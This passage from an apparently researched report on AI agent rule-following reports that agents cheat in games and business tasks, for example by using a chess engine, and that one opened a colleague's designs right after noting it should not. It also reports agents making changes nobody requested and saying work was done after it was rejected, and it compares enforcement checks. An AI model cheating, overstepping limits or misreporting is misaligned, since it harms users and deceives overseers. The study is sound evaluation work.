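| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 100% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 55% | 47% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 94% | 70% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 100% | 72% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 100% | 75% | – |
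| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 40% | 75% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 55% | 78% | – |

The averages include a category that measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. The last column uses only chess for the board games.

Across the nine agents, conduct in board games did not predict conduct with business documents; the correlation between the two columns is about −0.07. Nine agents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never cheated in the games and always cheated in the business tasks. An agent that did not cheat in one setting may also have simply missed the opportunity. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and they cheated less often when they found one.

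Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated 59% of the time. Phan and colleagues also repeated an earlier chess test with one sentence of the prompt changed. When the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which they can't do on their own, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When it asked them to show their ability against other players, the rates fell to 15% and 0%.

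These drops may occur because the clearer wording corrects an honest misunderstanding about what the task allows, or because it alerts the agent that someone is checking. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest, so suspicion alone doesn't seem to deter them. But finding the bait may itself cause suspicion, which would raise the 74.6% figure.

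Agents sometimes break rules they understand. While designing a protein in a test of its abilities, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's designs, then opened them with its next command. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models performance targets in workplace scenarios. The rate at which they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and some models later judged their own actions unethical.

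A plain instruction is still worth adding, because it takes almost no effort. In the cybersecurity exercises of *Every Model Cheats* (2026), models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks without a warning, 18.6% with a standard warning and 8.5% with a severe one, and the warnings didn't lower the average solve rate.

### Is performance with checks the only figure that matters?

A company could reasonably object that it would never let an agent issue refunds without safeguards. A well-built deployment includes checks, so the company only needs to know how the agent performs with them.

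Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this view in *LEANGUARD*. Their software checks each command against formal rules, and they proved mathematically that it admits only commands those rules allow. In τ²-bench, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the software and none with it. Task success did not change significantly, going from 72.7% without the software to 70.9% with it.

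However, Sankar and colleagues could formalise only the part of each policy that the software can check. A language model that judged the conversations against the whole policy still found a breach in 6.5% of them, down from 9.7%. The judge was also one of the models under test, so these rates are approximate.

Some rules govern what the agent tells people. Zhou and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave incorrect guidance. A check on refund commands would not have stopped the chatbot from promising a refund. For this reason, Yu and colleagues exclude rules about speech from their system.

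Some permitted actions are wrong in context. In 54% of τ²-bench's telecom conversations, Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution, most often by turning on roaming. Zhang and colleagues found that all of these changes were allowed but nobody had requested them, so the researchers' checks blocked none of them.

**Some rules depend on facts outside the database.** *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that certain airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling. Software can check what the customer wrote, but not whether it is true.

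**An agent can misreport what happened.** In a separate test of project tasks, Zhang and colleagues' software rejected 86 of Qwen3.6-35B's entries, but 70 of the agent's replies read as though it had done the work. Telling the agent about the rejection in the same turn solved this problem. That might not help with an agent like the one that restarted its Magic turn without reporting it, because that agent had already detected its mistake.

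Even where software can check a rule, the check may miss many violations. *ActPlane* (2026) used 38 rules from software projects and found that three common kinds of check detected only 34% to 40% of violations, while its own system detected 77.2%. The agent's own restraint still matters at that higher rate, because an agent that attempts a violation in 10% of its tasks would commit about 23 undetected violations per 1,000 tasks, compared with about 2 for an agent that attempts one in 1% of its tasks.

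Very strict checks can also prevent useful work. In a second benchmark, which tests resistance to malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The company is right that performance with checks best predicts results where the checks apply. The same trial can also show how the agent itself behaves if the company logs every refused command and has people review a sample of conversations for breaches the software can't detect.

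### Which test fits which use

| Kind of use | Most informative test | Figures to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options that software supplies | Enforced play with a legal-move list | Results compared with a random legal player's |
| Working in software that blocks every forbidden action | Enforced play with retries and no list | Task success and refused attempts |
| Customer service under a partly enforced policy | τ²-bench, with and without added checks | pass^k and forbidden changes |
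| Answering questions about fees, taxes or rulebooks | Zhou and colleagues' problems, rerun on current models, or the tabletop LudoBench | Correct answers and relevant rules left out |
| Long tasks in which the agent keeps the only record | Free-form play, replayed through an engine afterwards | Share of runs without an error |
| Ruling on the actions of people or other agents | Referee tests with known correct rulings | Violations missed, especially after a bad argument |
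| Work with little supervision and tempting shortcuts | The tests by Roth and colleagues and Phan and colleagues, plus trials in the intended setting | Breaches with and without a plain statement of the rule |
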